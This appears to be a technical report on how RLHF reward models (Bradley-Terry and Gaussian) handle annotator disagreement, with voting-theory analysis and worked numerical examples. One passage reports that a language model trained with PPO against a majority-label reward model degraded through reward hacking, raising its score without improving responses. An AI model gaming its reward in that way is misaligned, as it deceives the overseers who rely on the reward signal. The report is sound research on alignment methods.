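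This limit comes from assuming the same amount of noise for every response, not from the logistic curve. Any model that turns the difference between two scores into a probability using an increasing curve, including Thurstone's model with equal noise for every response, must give C and P the same score if they tie. It then predicts that they do equally well against B, but in the example C gets 92% against B and P gets 63%. A Gaussian reward model can match all three votes by giving P a larger variance.

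This conflict often doesn't show up in real datasets. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison. With two responses to a prompt, there are no other margins that theirs must add up with, so separate scores for every response could match every vote that isn't unanimous. However, a reward model calculates its scores from the text. If C, P and B are three styles that compete on different prompts, a network that scores responses by style faces the same constraint. In some datasets, the conflict can appear within a single prompt. PersonalLLM has about eight responses per prompt, which makes 28 pairs, but eight scores have only seven independent differences.

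### Do trained reward models shrink their margins?

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained some Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and others on majority labels, using four datasets with split votes. The models trained on soft labels had smaller margins than the others. Fang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement by shrinking the margin.

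The smaller margins also gave better predictions on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the Brier score was 0.236 for soft labels and 0.295 for majority labels, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for every pair. For PersonalLLM, where the ten "annotators" are reward models, the cross-entropy was 0.729 with soft labels and 1.251 with majority labels, though accuracy was almost equal (59.2% and 59.5%).

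The advantage didn't hold on RewardBench, a benchmark where one response is supposed to be clearly better and large margins therefore do less harm. There, the majority-label model trained on MultiPref was more accurate and had the better Brier score (0.194 against 0.209).

This experiment compares two kinds of training label, so it doesn't establish that the margins shrink on the pairs people disagree about. Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with a soft label of exactly 0.5, so their models never trained on a pair whose best margin is 0. In MultiPref, with four annotators and half-votes for ties, the most divided remaining label is 0.625, which has a best margin of 0.51.

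Zhang and colleagues looked at divided and agreed pairs separately. They trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels or on every annotation, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the predicted probability of whichever response the model scored higher. This probability can't fall below 0.5, and it measures the size of the margin whether or not the model picked the right response. A pair counts as agreed if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and as tied if most annotators called it a tie.

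| Dataset and training labels | Agreed pairs | Divided pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| MultiPref, every annotation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, every annotation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Training on every annotation made the predictions less decisive, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. But in MultiPref the average prediction fell by 0.12 on agreed pairs and 0.14 on divided pairs, so the model still favoured one response almost equally strongly in both. In HelpSteer2 the gap between agreed and divided pairs was slightly larger, but most of it was already there with majority labels. Histograms of the majority-label model's predictions on MultiPref also look similar for agreed and divided pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used small margins to pick out divided pairs, the AUROC was slightly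 below 0.5, so the margin was no better than guessing.

Models trained to predict scores directly can have the same problem as those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority's helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its average gap between two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.34 on pairs where annotators had significant preferences on both sides, but only 0.86 on tied pairs. A larger Bradley-Terry model, Skywork's with 27 billion parameters, also had the problem. Its confidence averaged 0.84 on MultiPref's agreed pairs and was still 0.76 on its tied pairs.

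The two sets of results are compatible. Soft labels and separate annotations have the same target, and both made margins smaller overall. The log-odds formula gives the best margin for a pair when the vote share is known and nothing else constrains the scores. On a new pair, a network has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, and express that prediction with two scores that must also work in other comparisons. The three-response example shows that even a perfect fit can still leave a large margin on a pair people disagree about.

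The low numbers for tied pairs suggest another reason. Almost any network will give nearly the same score to two responses that are nearly the same. Divided pairs often differ visibly, most commonly in length or format. If longer answers win slightly more often across the dataset, a network can learn to score the longer answer higher every time, including on prompts where people disagree about length. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

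Chance also accounts for part of the result. With only three to five votes per pair, some pairs count as divided because one annotator made a mistake, and a perfect model would be just as confident about those as about agreed pairs. So we shouldn't expect the two columns to differ as much as the votes do. In the same study, though, distributional reward models identified divided pairs better than chance, so some of the disagreement was predictable from the text.

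### When is a Bradley-Terry score good enough?

A small margin is correct if the task is to predict a vote on one pair. If a developer knows only that 60% of people prefer A, and nothing about the next annotator, the best prediction is a 0.6 probability that the annotator will choose A, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41. This margin looks too small only in comparison with the larger one from a majority label, which overstates that probability.

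A correct margin also has a sensible effect on training if the penalty is strong enough. Under the penalised objective from the first section, with β = 1, training multiplies the language model's odds of A over B by p/(1 − p). A 50:50 vote leaves the odds unchanged, and a 60:40 vote multiplies them by 1.5. But with β = 0.1, the same 60:40 vote multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model almost never produces the response that 40% of people prefer.

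Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry on other grounds. Their requirement, that a reward model get the order right, means that for any two responses

(r̂_1 − r̂_2) · (r_1 − r_2) > 0

where r̂ is the learned score and r is the true one. They regard accurate probabilities as a potentially harder goal that developers can do without, much as people use image classifiers that are overconfident but usually right. They even propose dropping the Bradley-Terry model for an ordinary classifier that looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

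This defence assumes that there is a true order to recover. If true scores are fixed and annotators make more mistakes when two scores are close, an even split can only mean that the responses are equally good. That assumption is reasonable if the disagreement is noise. In the example with C, P and B, though, it implies that the 37 people who prefer B to P are mistaken about P, when they simply dislike it.

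Halpern and colleagues start from a similar premise, that the order of the scores largely determines what a trained language model does, but reach the opposite conclusion. A single order can only place A above B or B above A, so they count its prediction as 1 or 0. On a 60:40 pair, even the best single reward therefore gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Their combination of several reward models beats that baseline. This is a fair criticism of using one order for everybody, but not of the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because a margin of 0.41 gives a probability of about 0.6, which would score 0 on the same pair.

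Fang and colleagues tested Bradley-Terry models trained on MultiPref in best-of-N selection, which ignores the size of the margins, and in PPO, which uses it. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model judged the results. Soft labels and majority labels performed similarly in best-of-N. During PPO, the language model trained against the majority-label reward model soon got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking (raising the score without improving the response). The one trained against the soft-label reward model held up better. The experiment covered only one dataset and one small language model, but the result is what we'd expect if inflated margins cause harm through PPO.

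Small margins also slow reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when the rewards for a language model's responses vary little, however accurate the reward model is. Slow learning may be what a developer wants on prompts that divide people, but it wastes training on prompts where they agree, and Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref model had lost almost as much confidence on agreed pairs as on divided ones. A developer can compensate by lowering β, but that strengthens the effect of every margin by the same factor, including those on pairs that divide people.

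## Whose preferences does a single reward serve?

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, however many people it learns from. When those people disagree, fitting the model effectively treats their comparisons as votes and ranks the responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. This rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and after reinforcement learning, the policy can almost always give the response the majority prefers, even when that majority is narrow.

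### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the obvious example, and the instructions can be another. Some annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one, but the inputs to a reward model trained on the combined data don't include which criterion each annotator used. Momentary lapses also count as hidden context, so the term covers both the stable preferences and the noise discussed earlier in this report.

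Formally, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and varies from one comparison to the next. The probability that a beats b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with ties counting as half. The reward model has to replace all the values of u(a, z) with a single number. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose reward models that output a distribution, which the next section describes.)

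### Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

In the previous section's example with three answers, the fitted scores ranked the answers by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in this order if comparisons are unlimited, developers sample pairs uniformly at random from all the responses, and each response has a separate score that can take any value.

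The proof uses the fact, seen in that example, that each response's average predicted share at the best fit equals its Borda count. Raising a response's score raises its predicted share against every opponent, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats RLHF as a form of voting, reports that the same identity appears in a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

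An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs shows how far this order can be from what people would want on average. The names of the three responses are added here:

| People | Utility of the bold response | Utility of the solid response | Utility of the plain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

The bold response beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the solid response beats the plain one by 90 to 10. The bold response's average win rate is therefore 0.60, while the solid one's is (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65. A Bradley-Terry model ranks the solid response first, even though most people prefer the bold one, which has the highest average utility, more than twice that of the solid one.

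The Borda count rewards responses that few people object to. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that it favours bland candidates over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result also depends on which responses developers include in the comparisons. If they compared only the bold and solid responses, the bold one would win. With all three, it wins if the plain response makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses. Adding two paraphrases of the bold response is enough to make it win, because the plain response is then only a fifth of the pool. Language models produce many near-duplicates of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. The survey describes a corrected loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though developers then have to decide how to measure closeness.

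If developers replace each vote share with the majority's choice before fitting, the scores instead follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The bold response wins two contests and comes first. So the choice between hard and soft labels can decide which response a language model learns to give.

A real reward model calculates scores from text and can't set each one freely, so even the weak guarantees of the Borda count can fail. If each score could be set freely, a response that everybody prefers to another would always score higher. The survey reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so if the two responses differ mainly in a feature that matters for other comparisons, the best overall fit may put them in the wrong order.

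### A mild majority against an intense minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. The majority gains a little, but the low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

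The example has no utilities, but some invented ones show what goes wrong. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10:

| Customers | Share | Utility of including the information | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | Leave it out |
| Low-income | 20% | +10 | Include it |

Including it has an average utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so the chatbot should include it if the aim is to help customers as much as possible on average. But the vote is 80 to 20 against including it, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the shorter answer a reward that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

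Now suppose the low-income students gain only 2. The average becomes −0.4, and leaving the information out is the right choice. The votes are still 80 to 20, so the company cannot tell from the data which situation it is in.

Anonymous comparisons can't determine the average reward, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they can't always determine even which response has the higher average. Their proof uses two populations, each split evenly between two responses. In one, half the people gain 3 from getting the first response instead of the second and half lose 1, for an average of +1. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average of −1. The votes are identical, so any method that uses only the votes must produce the same ranking for both populations and get one of them wrong.

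They also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry ranking does match average utility. If each person's utility for a response is the average plus a deviation, the ranking is correct when the deviations for different responses are independent and have the same distribution (which also has to put some probability on small differences). This generalizes the equal-noise assumption behind the Bradley-Terry model. It fits annotators who make similar random errors about every response, but not the Pell Grant question, where income matters a great deal for one answer and hardly at all for the other. Independence is also doubtful for lasting tastes, since somebody who likes one long answer will probably like the next one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a ranking can still be correct when the condition fails.

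Average utility isn't the only reasonable target. The Borda count of a response equals the average percentile at which people place it among the alternatives. Nobody can place a response higher than first, which limits the influence of a low-income student who desperately needs the information, but also that of a fanatic. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility also doesn't reflect how utility is distributed. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about the worst-off would choose the first.

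### How much average utility can a method lose?

Since no method can always find the best response, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far a method's results can fall below the best possible. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, and one with a distortion of 5 could deliver only a fifth of it.

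In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses between x and y according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y)))

Here β measures how sharply people's choices respond to a difference in utility. At β = 1, someone chooses the best possible response over the worst only 73% of the time. At β = 10, they choose the better response 73% of the time when the utilities differ by just 0.1, and they almost always choose the best over the worst.

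The bounds assume unlimited comparisons:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far training moves the language model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exact expression behind "about β/2" is (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which equals 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10. RLHF's upper bound without a limit is the square of this expression, or 25 at β = 10. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

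People who choose more decisively are harder to serve because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. For example, suppose β = 10 and one response in a large set is special. About 5% of people get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 95% get 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. A person in the minority picks the special response practically every time, while a person in the majority is almost indifferent and picks it 47.5% of the time. These votes balance, so every comparison comes out at 50:50 and no method can identify the special response from them. Yet its average utility is 0.048, compared with 0.0095 for each of the others.

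The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a person's choice probability only 20 times as far from an even split (50 percentage points instead of 2.5), so votes understate its relative strength by a factor of 5. This distortion would disappear if choice probabilities rose linearly with utility, because vote shares would then reveal average utility. The distortion is small when β is small, because choice probabilities then stay near the middle of the curve, which is almost straight.

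Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible bound by training a model of pairwise vote shares instead of using scores. It then looks for a language model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other language model. Among the bold, solid and plain responses, it would always choose the bold one, which beats both others. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it gives each of the three some of the time. It would still leave out the Pell Grants, because 80% of customers vote for responses that omit them.

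RLHF's exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the language model can give. Consider three responses at β = 10:

| Response | Utility for 99.9% of people | Utility for 0.1% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Useful | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

Suppose the popular response makes up 99.9% of the responses annotators see. The useful and niche responses nearly always lose to it, but the niche one wins slightly more often (0.10% of the time against 0.06%) because its few fans always choose it. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks the niche response above the useful one, even though 73% of people would choose the useful one over it. This does no harm if the language model can give the popular response. But if the starting model almost never writes the popular response, and the limit on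 training stops that from changing, RLHF shifts probability from the useful response to the niche one, which has a hundredth of the average utility.

That is an extreme case, and distortion by definition measures only the worst case. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when developers sample the comparisons from the model they then train. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The bounds apply there too, so in the worst case the top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

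With more comparisons from each person, a method could in principle improve on the β/2 limit by using the pattern in that person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response head to head. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods.

### Optimisation amplifies the majority

The Borda theorem concerns the order of the scores, but what users see also depends on how hard developers train against them. In the penalised objective from the first section, that depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (The β in the distortion bounds is a different quantity, which describes how people choose.)

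The previous section worked out the effect on a 60:40 vote. More generally, if two responses are equally likely at the start and a share p of people prefer A, the trained model's odds of giving A are

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

or 1.5^(1/β) for the 60:40 vote. The table gives the probability of the majority's response after training:

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
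| 60:40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the language model reproduces the vote. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use values from 0.01 to 0.1, so the right-hand column shows a mild case of normal practice. These figures are exact optima, and actual training may stop before reaching them.

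Amplification is useful when the disagreement is noise. If everyone prefers A and 40% of the votes are mistakes, the model should give A every time. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators of HH-RLHF disagree on 37% of comparisons and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. In other cases variety is worth keeping, even if nobody feels strongly about it. When people are indifferent between two synonyms, a tiny lead for one can make a language model use it nearly all the time.

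Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty, which both keeps the language model close to its starting point and keeps its responses varied. They split the penalty into two terms with separate weights, so that developers can preserve variety without holding the model closer to its starting point. With the right weight, the model's responses match the vote shares, apart from the influence of the starting model. In their experiments, though, quality fell at that setting, and a compromise worked best.

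Matching the vote shares wouldn't solve the Pell Grant problem either. The chatbot would mention the grants in 20% of its answers, whoever was asking, so a low-income student would still miss the information four times out of five. A later section discusses ways to serve the two groups differently.

### Whose labels count, and for how much

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when developers train a model without recording who gave each label, which may feel to them like treating everyone equally. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the trained model chooses each of two options with the probability that the Bradley-Terry fit predicts. This corresponds to β = 1 in the table above, so there is no amplification.

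They prove that anonymous RLHF then gives each person the same expected benefit as they would get from a lottery that, for each question, picks one of the people who labelled it at random and follows that person's choice. This requires the questions in training and use to have the same distribution. A group's influence on a question is thus its share of the labels for that question. Whoever recruits the annotators sets those shares, whether or not they see this as deciding whose preferences matter.

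Developers have far more options if they record who gave each label. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that they can then train a model on any weighted average of people's preferences, including the plain average utility, by choosing each person's weight separately for each question. If every person must have the same weight on every question, at most one set of preferences can fit the votes exactly.

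Suppose the students in the Pell Grant example vote according to the Bradley-Terry model. High-income students, with a utility of −1, vote to include the information 27% of the time, and low-income students, with +10, almost always do. With equal weights, 42% of the votes favour including it. The average utility of +1.2 corresponds to a probability of σ(1.2), or 77%. For the weighted share of votes to reach 77%, the labels from the low-income 20% would need 68% of the weight on this question. On a question about essay style, where income doesn't matter, they might need no extra weight.

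The weights can correct the result, but to choose them the company has to know how much each group cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate this by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. This takes many comparisons per person, and it measures how much people care by how consistently they choose. A low-income student who is unsure what a Pell Grant is might choose inconsistently even when the issue matters a lot to them.

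They applied this approach to four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and chatbot responses. The chatbot dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,387 annotators. Some of them did worse under anonymous RLHF than they would have with random answers. Some also did worse than random under the model that maximised average utility, so this harm isn't specific to RLHF. Guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit removed the harm, but higher minimums reduced average utility more.

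The same datasets give some reason to think that the worst cases are rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing a person at random and following all their preferences can lose almost all of the achievable average utility. On the four datasets, this method lost only a limited fraction. In the kidney and food donation data, people differed mostly in how much they cared, and less in which option they preferred. In the chatbot data, they did prefer different options, but even there the data didn't show the split that the proof requires, in which a small group with intense preferences faces a large, mildly opposed majority.

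### Can annotators gain by misreporting?

If a reward model works like an election, voters may have reasons to vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for encouraging this. In the earlier example, the 60% of people who love the bold response rank the solid one second and the plain one last. Suppose slightly more than a sixth of them claim to prefer the plain response to the solid one, while still answering truthfully about the bold one. The solid response's share against the plain one then falls from 90% to just under 80%, its Borda count drops below 0.60, and the bold response wins.

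In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, by contrast, honest voting is the best strategy under anonymous RLHF for people who always choose the option they prefer. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens after training. The Borda argument assumes that training concentrates on the top response, so a false vote about the solid and plain responses can decide the winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the trained model keeps choosing between two options and follows the vote shares, so a person who lies about the solid and plain responses gets a worse result whenever the model has to choose between those two. Since developers usually train with a small penalty weight, the Borda argument seems closer to practice, although an annotator would need to know a lot about other people's votes to benefit from a false one.

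Exaggeration takes less knowledge. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, people always gain by acting as if they cared more than they do. Someone who would otherwise pick A 73% of the time does best to pick it every time. Paid annotators may have little reason to exaggerate, but customers have more when their feedback shapes a product they use every day. If everyone exaggerated, the votes would lose the little information they contain about how much people care, which is equivalent to raising β in the distortion bounds.

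## How does a Gaussian reward model represent disagreement?

A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean, which places it on a scale of quality, and a variance, which describes how widely people's opinions of it spread. A response that divides people can therefore have a large variance, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. With this variance, a Gaussian model can fit the three answers that the Bradley-Terry model could not, but it still cannot represent some other patterns of disagreement.

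### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to explain why people who compare the same two objects twice sometimes change their answer. He proposed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time. The impressions form a bell curve, whose centre is the object's value on the scale. An ambiguous object has a wide curve and a clear one has a narrow curve. In its general form the law is

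S_1 − S_2 = x_12 · √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2)

Here S_1 and S_2 are the two values, and σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of the two curves. The correlation ρ describes whether the two impressions rise and fall together. The number x_12 is the share of votes for the first object, converted to standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%).

Thurstone then simplified the law in stages. Case I covers one person who judges each pair many times, and Case II covers a group whose members judge each pair once. Case III sets ρ to zero, as most Gaussian reward models do. Case V also makes all the standard deviations equal, which gives the equal-noise model and the same problem as Bradley-Terry. Thurstone warned against assuming the standard deviations are equal without testing this.

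In Case I, the spread measures one person's inconsistency, while in Case II it combines the inconsistency of each person in a group with lasting differences between them. We therefore can't tell from a large variance in Case II whether two groups firmly disagree about a response or many people are each unsure about it.

Another of Thurstone's papers, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, shows why unequal spreads matter. Three specimens have standard deviations in the ratio 4 : 6 : 9. The second lies 4 units above the first, and the third lies 6 units above the second. In both cases 71% of judges prefer the better specimen, even though the second gap is 50% larger. A developer who assumed equal spreads would conclude that the gaps were the same.

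### The formula and the loss

Fang and colleagues apply the model to chatbot responses. An annotator's utility for each response is a random draw from that response's own normal distribution:

U_A ~ N(r_A, s_A²) and U_B ~ N(r_B, s_B²)

The annotator prefers A if U_A − U_B is positive. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal. Its mean is r_A − r_B and its variance is the sum of the two variances, a step that *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also sets out. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the normalised margin,

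z = (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)

and the probability that the difference is positive is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A normalised margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.84 and a margin of 2 gives 0.98.

If a share p of annotators prefer A, the soft-label loss is

−p · log Φ(z) − (1 − p) · log Φ(−z)

which is lowest when Φ(z) = p. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the hard-label version, −log Φ(z) for a comparison that A won.

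A Gaussian reward model differs from a Bradley-Terry model mainly in its scale, which depends on the two responses being compared. Bradley-Terry fixes the scale at one, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out. Replacing the logistic curve with Φ makes little difference, because σ(x) and Φ(x/1.7) never differ by more than about one percentage point.

### One network with two outputs

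Fang and colleagues build their network like an ordinary reward model, but with two outputs on a shared backbone. The backbone turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, ψ, and each output is a weighted sum of that list:

r = w_r · ψ

s² = softplus(w_v · ψ), where softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^t)

A variance can't be negative, so the softplus function converts the weighted sum to a positive number. It turns −2 into 0.13, 0 into 0.69 and 2 into 2.13. Other designs predict the logarithm of the standard deviation or take an absolute value. The second output adds only about 4,096 weights to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

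The network calculates a response's mean and variance without the competing response as input, so the response has the same variance in every comparison. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of annotators will prefer A, but only 60% do. Training has to lower z from 1.28 to 0.25, which it can do by narrowing the gap between the means or raising either variance. This pair alone doesn't determine which of these changes, so the result depends on the other comparisons that involve A or similar responses.

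### The three answers again

In the earlier example, no three Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce the votes on the competent answer C, the polarising answer P and the basic answer B. A Gaussian model can, with means of 0 for B and 1 for both C and P, and standard deviations of 0.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 3 for P:

| Pair | Difference in means | Combined standard deviation | Normalised margin | Predicted share | Actual share |
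|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 1 | √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| P over B | 1 | √(9 + 0.25) = 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| C over P | 0 | √(0.25 + 9) = 3.04 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C and P are equally far above B on average, but opinions of P vary so much that 37% of people still put it below B. We can infer this spread because P does worse than C against B. The tie between C and P doesn't show it, because variance has no effect on the prediction when the means are equal.

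The fitted numbers also predict how often people rank P first, second and last, to within one percentage point of the actual 50%, 13% and 37%. But three responses are too few for a serious test. Thurstone counted two unknowns for each object, minus one for the arbitrary zero and one for the arbitrary unit, so n objects have 2n − 2 unknowns. Three responses therefore have four unknowns but only three vote shares to match, one for each pair. Five responses have eight unknowns and ten shares, so the model can fail to fit the data. A typical PersonalLLM prompt has eight responses, which give 14 unknowns and 28 shares.

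### What ties and strong preferences add

Zhang and colleagues designed a Gaussian model that learns from ties and the strength of each preference as well as from the winner. They divide the possible differences in utility into five ranges, one for each label an annotator can give. The last two columns show how often each label would occur for two pairs whose responses have equal means:

| Label | U_A − U_B | Share if the combined standard deviation is 0.5 | Share if it is 3 |
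|---|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1.5 or more | 0.1% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 16% | 13% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 68% | 13% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 16% | 13% |
| B significantly better | −1.5 or less | 0.1% | 31% |

If annotators could only choose a winner, they would split 50:50 on both pairs, but with five labels the pairs are easy to tell apart. The first pair could be the two nearly identical explanations of photosynthesis from an earlier section, and the second could be the limerick and the formal paragraph.

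Graded labels can determine both the mean difference in utility and the combined standard deviation because the thresholds between grades are fixed distances on the utility scale. A choice of winner depends only on z, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds for preferring A slightly and significantly are 0.5 and 1.5, and 60% of annotators prefer A at least slightly, including 40% who prefer it significantly. The lower threshold must then be 0.253 standard deviations below the mean difference, and the upper one 0.253 above it. The thresholds are one unit of utility apart, so one unit is 0.507 standard deviations. The combined standard deviation is therefore 1.97, and the mean difference is 1.

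The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the share of annotators who chose each of the five labels and the shares the model predicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, by contrast, ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training with the five-label loss made the model more reliable at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed (the scores are in a later section).

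The thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 suit HelpSteer2 particularly well because its preferences come from whole-point differences between ratings, and the thresholds fall halfway between whole points. MultiPref's annotators, by contrast, chose the words "slightly" and "significantly" themselves, so if one person says "significantly" where another would say "slightly", the model has to treat the difference in wording as a difference in preference.

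Zhang and colleagues also put Thurstone's correlation back. During training, the variance of U_A − U_B is

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ · s_A · s_B

where ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant η. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1 for η and kept whichever worked best on development data. The reasoning is that one person will probably give similar utilities to similar responses. Two limericks about photosynthesis might each have a standard deviation of 3, because some people love limericks and others hate them, but nearly everybody will think that the two are about equally good.

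The tie share is only a rough guide to this correlation. Suppose the limericks have equal means and 90% of annotators call them a tie. With independent utilities, the model predicts that 9% will. Setting ρ to the tie share, 0.9, raises the prediction to 29%, so training would still have to shrink the limericks' variances to fit the votes, even if opinions of limericks vary as much as before.

There are no votes to supply ρ when the trained model meets a new pair. Zhang and colleagues then look for disagreement by calculating

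|r_A − r_B| − λ(s_A + s_B)

with λ tuned on 500 examples. A low value marks a pair as probably divided. This measure can separate the two photosynthesis pairs, which both have a normalised margin of zero, because only the pair with the limerick has a large variance. It would also flag the two limericks as a divided pair, since both have large variances and the formula takes no account of their similarity.

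Zhang and colleagues found training more stable when they replaced Φ with the logistic function. A standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a fitted s of 1 describes a wider spread than it would with Φ.

### Where the Gaussian model falls short

On a single pair with only winners recorded, a Gaussian model has no advantage over Bradley-Terry. A 60:40 vote determines only the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation, which is about 0.25. The means might differ by 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1 for each response, or by 1 with a combined standard deviation of 3.95. The model can predict an exact 50:50 split only if the means are equal, because a larger variance moves the prediction closer to even but never all the way. If the means differ by 1, even a combined standard deviation of 40 leaves the prediction at 51%.

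A Gaussian model must also give the higher mean to the response that most people prefer. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so its mean is also its median, and it can't represent a small group whose intense preferences pull the average away from the typical opinion. In the Pell Grant example, most students voted against the answer with the information, so the model has to give that answer a lower mean even though its average utility was higher. The fitted mean is therefore not a reliable estimate of average utility.

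A Gaussian reward model cannot represent majority cycles, for the same reason. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the model would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. This is Condorcet's paradox. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) discusses it along with the failure of scalar rewards to capture such preferences. The model's variances can also be misleading. By giving C an enormous variance, the model can match A's win over B and predict about 50:50 for the other two pairs. Its average loss is then about 0.674, lower than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50:50 for every pair. This fit makes C look uniquely divisive, although the votes are symmetric across all three responses.

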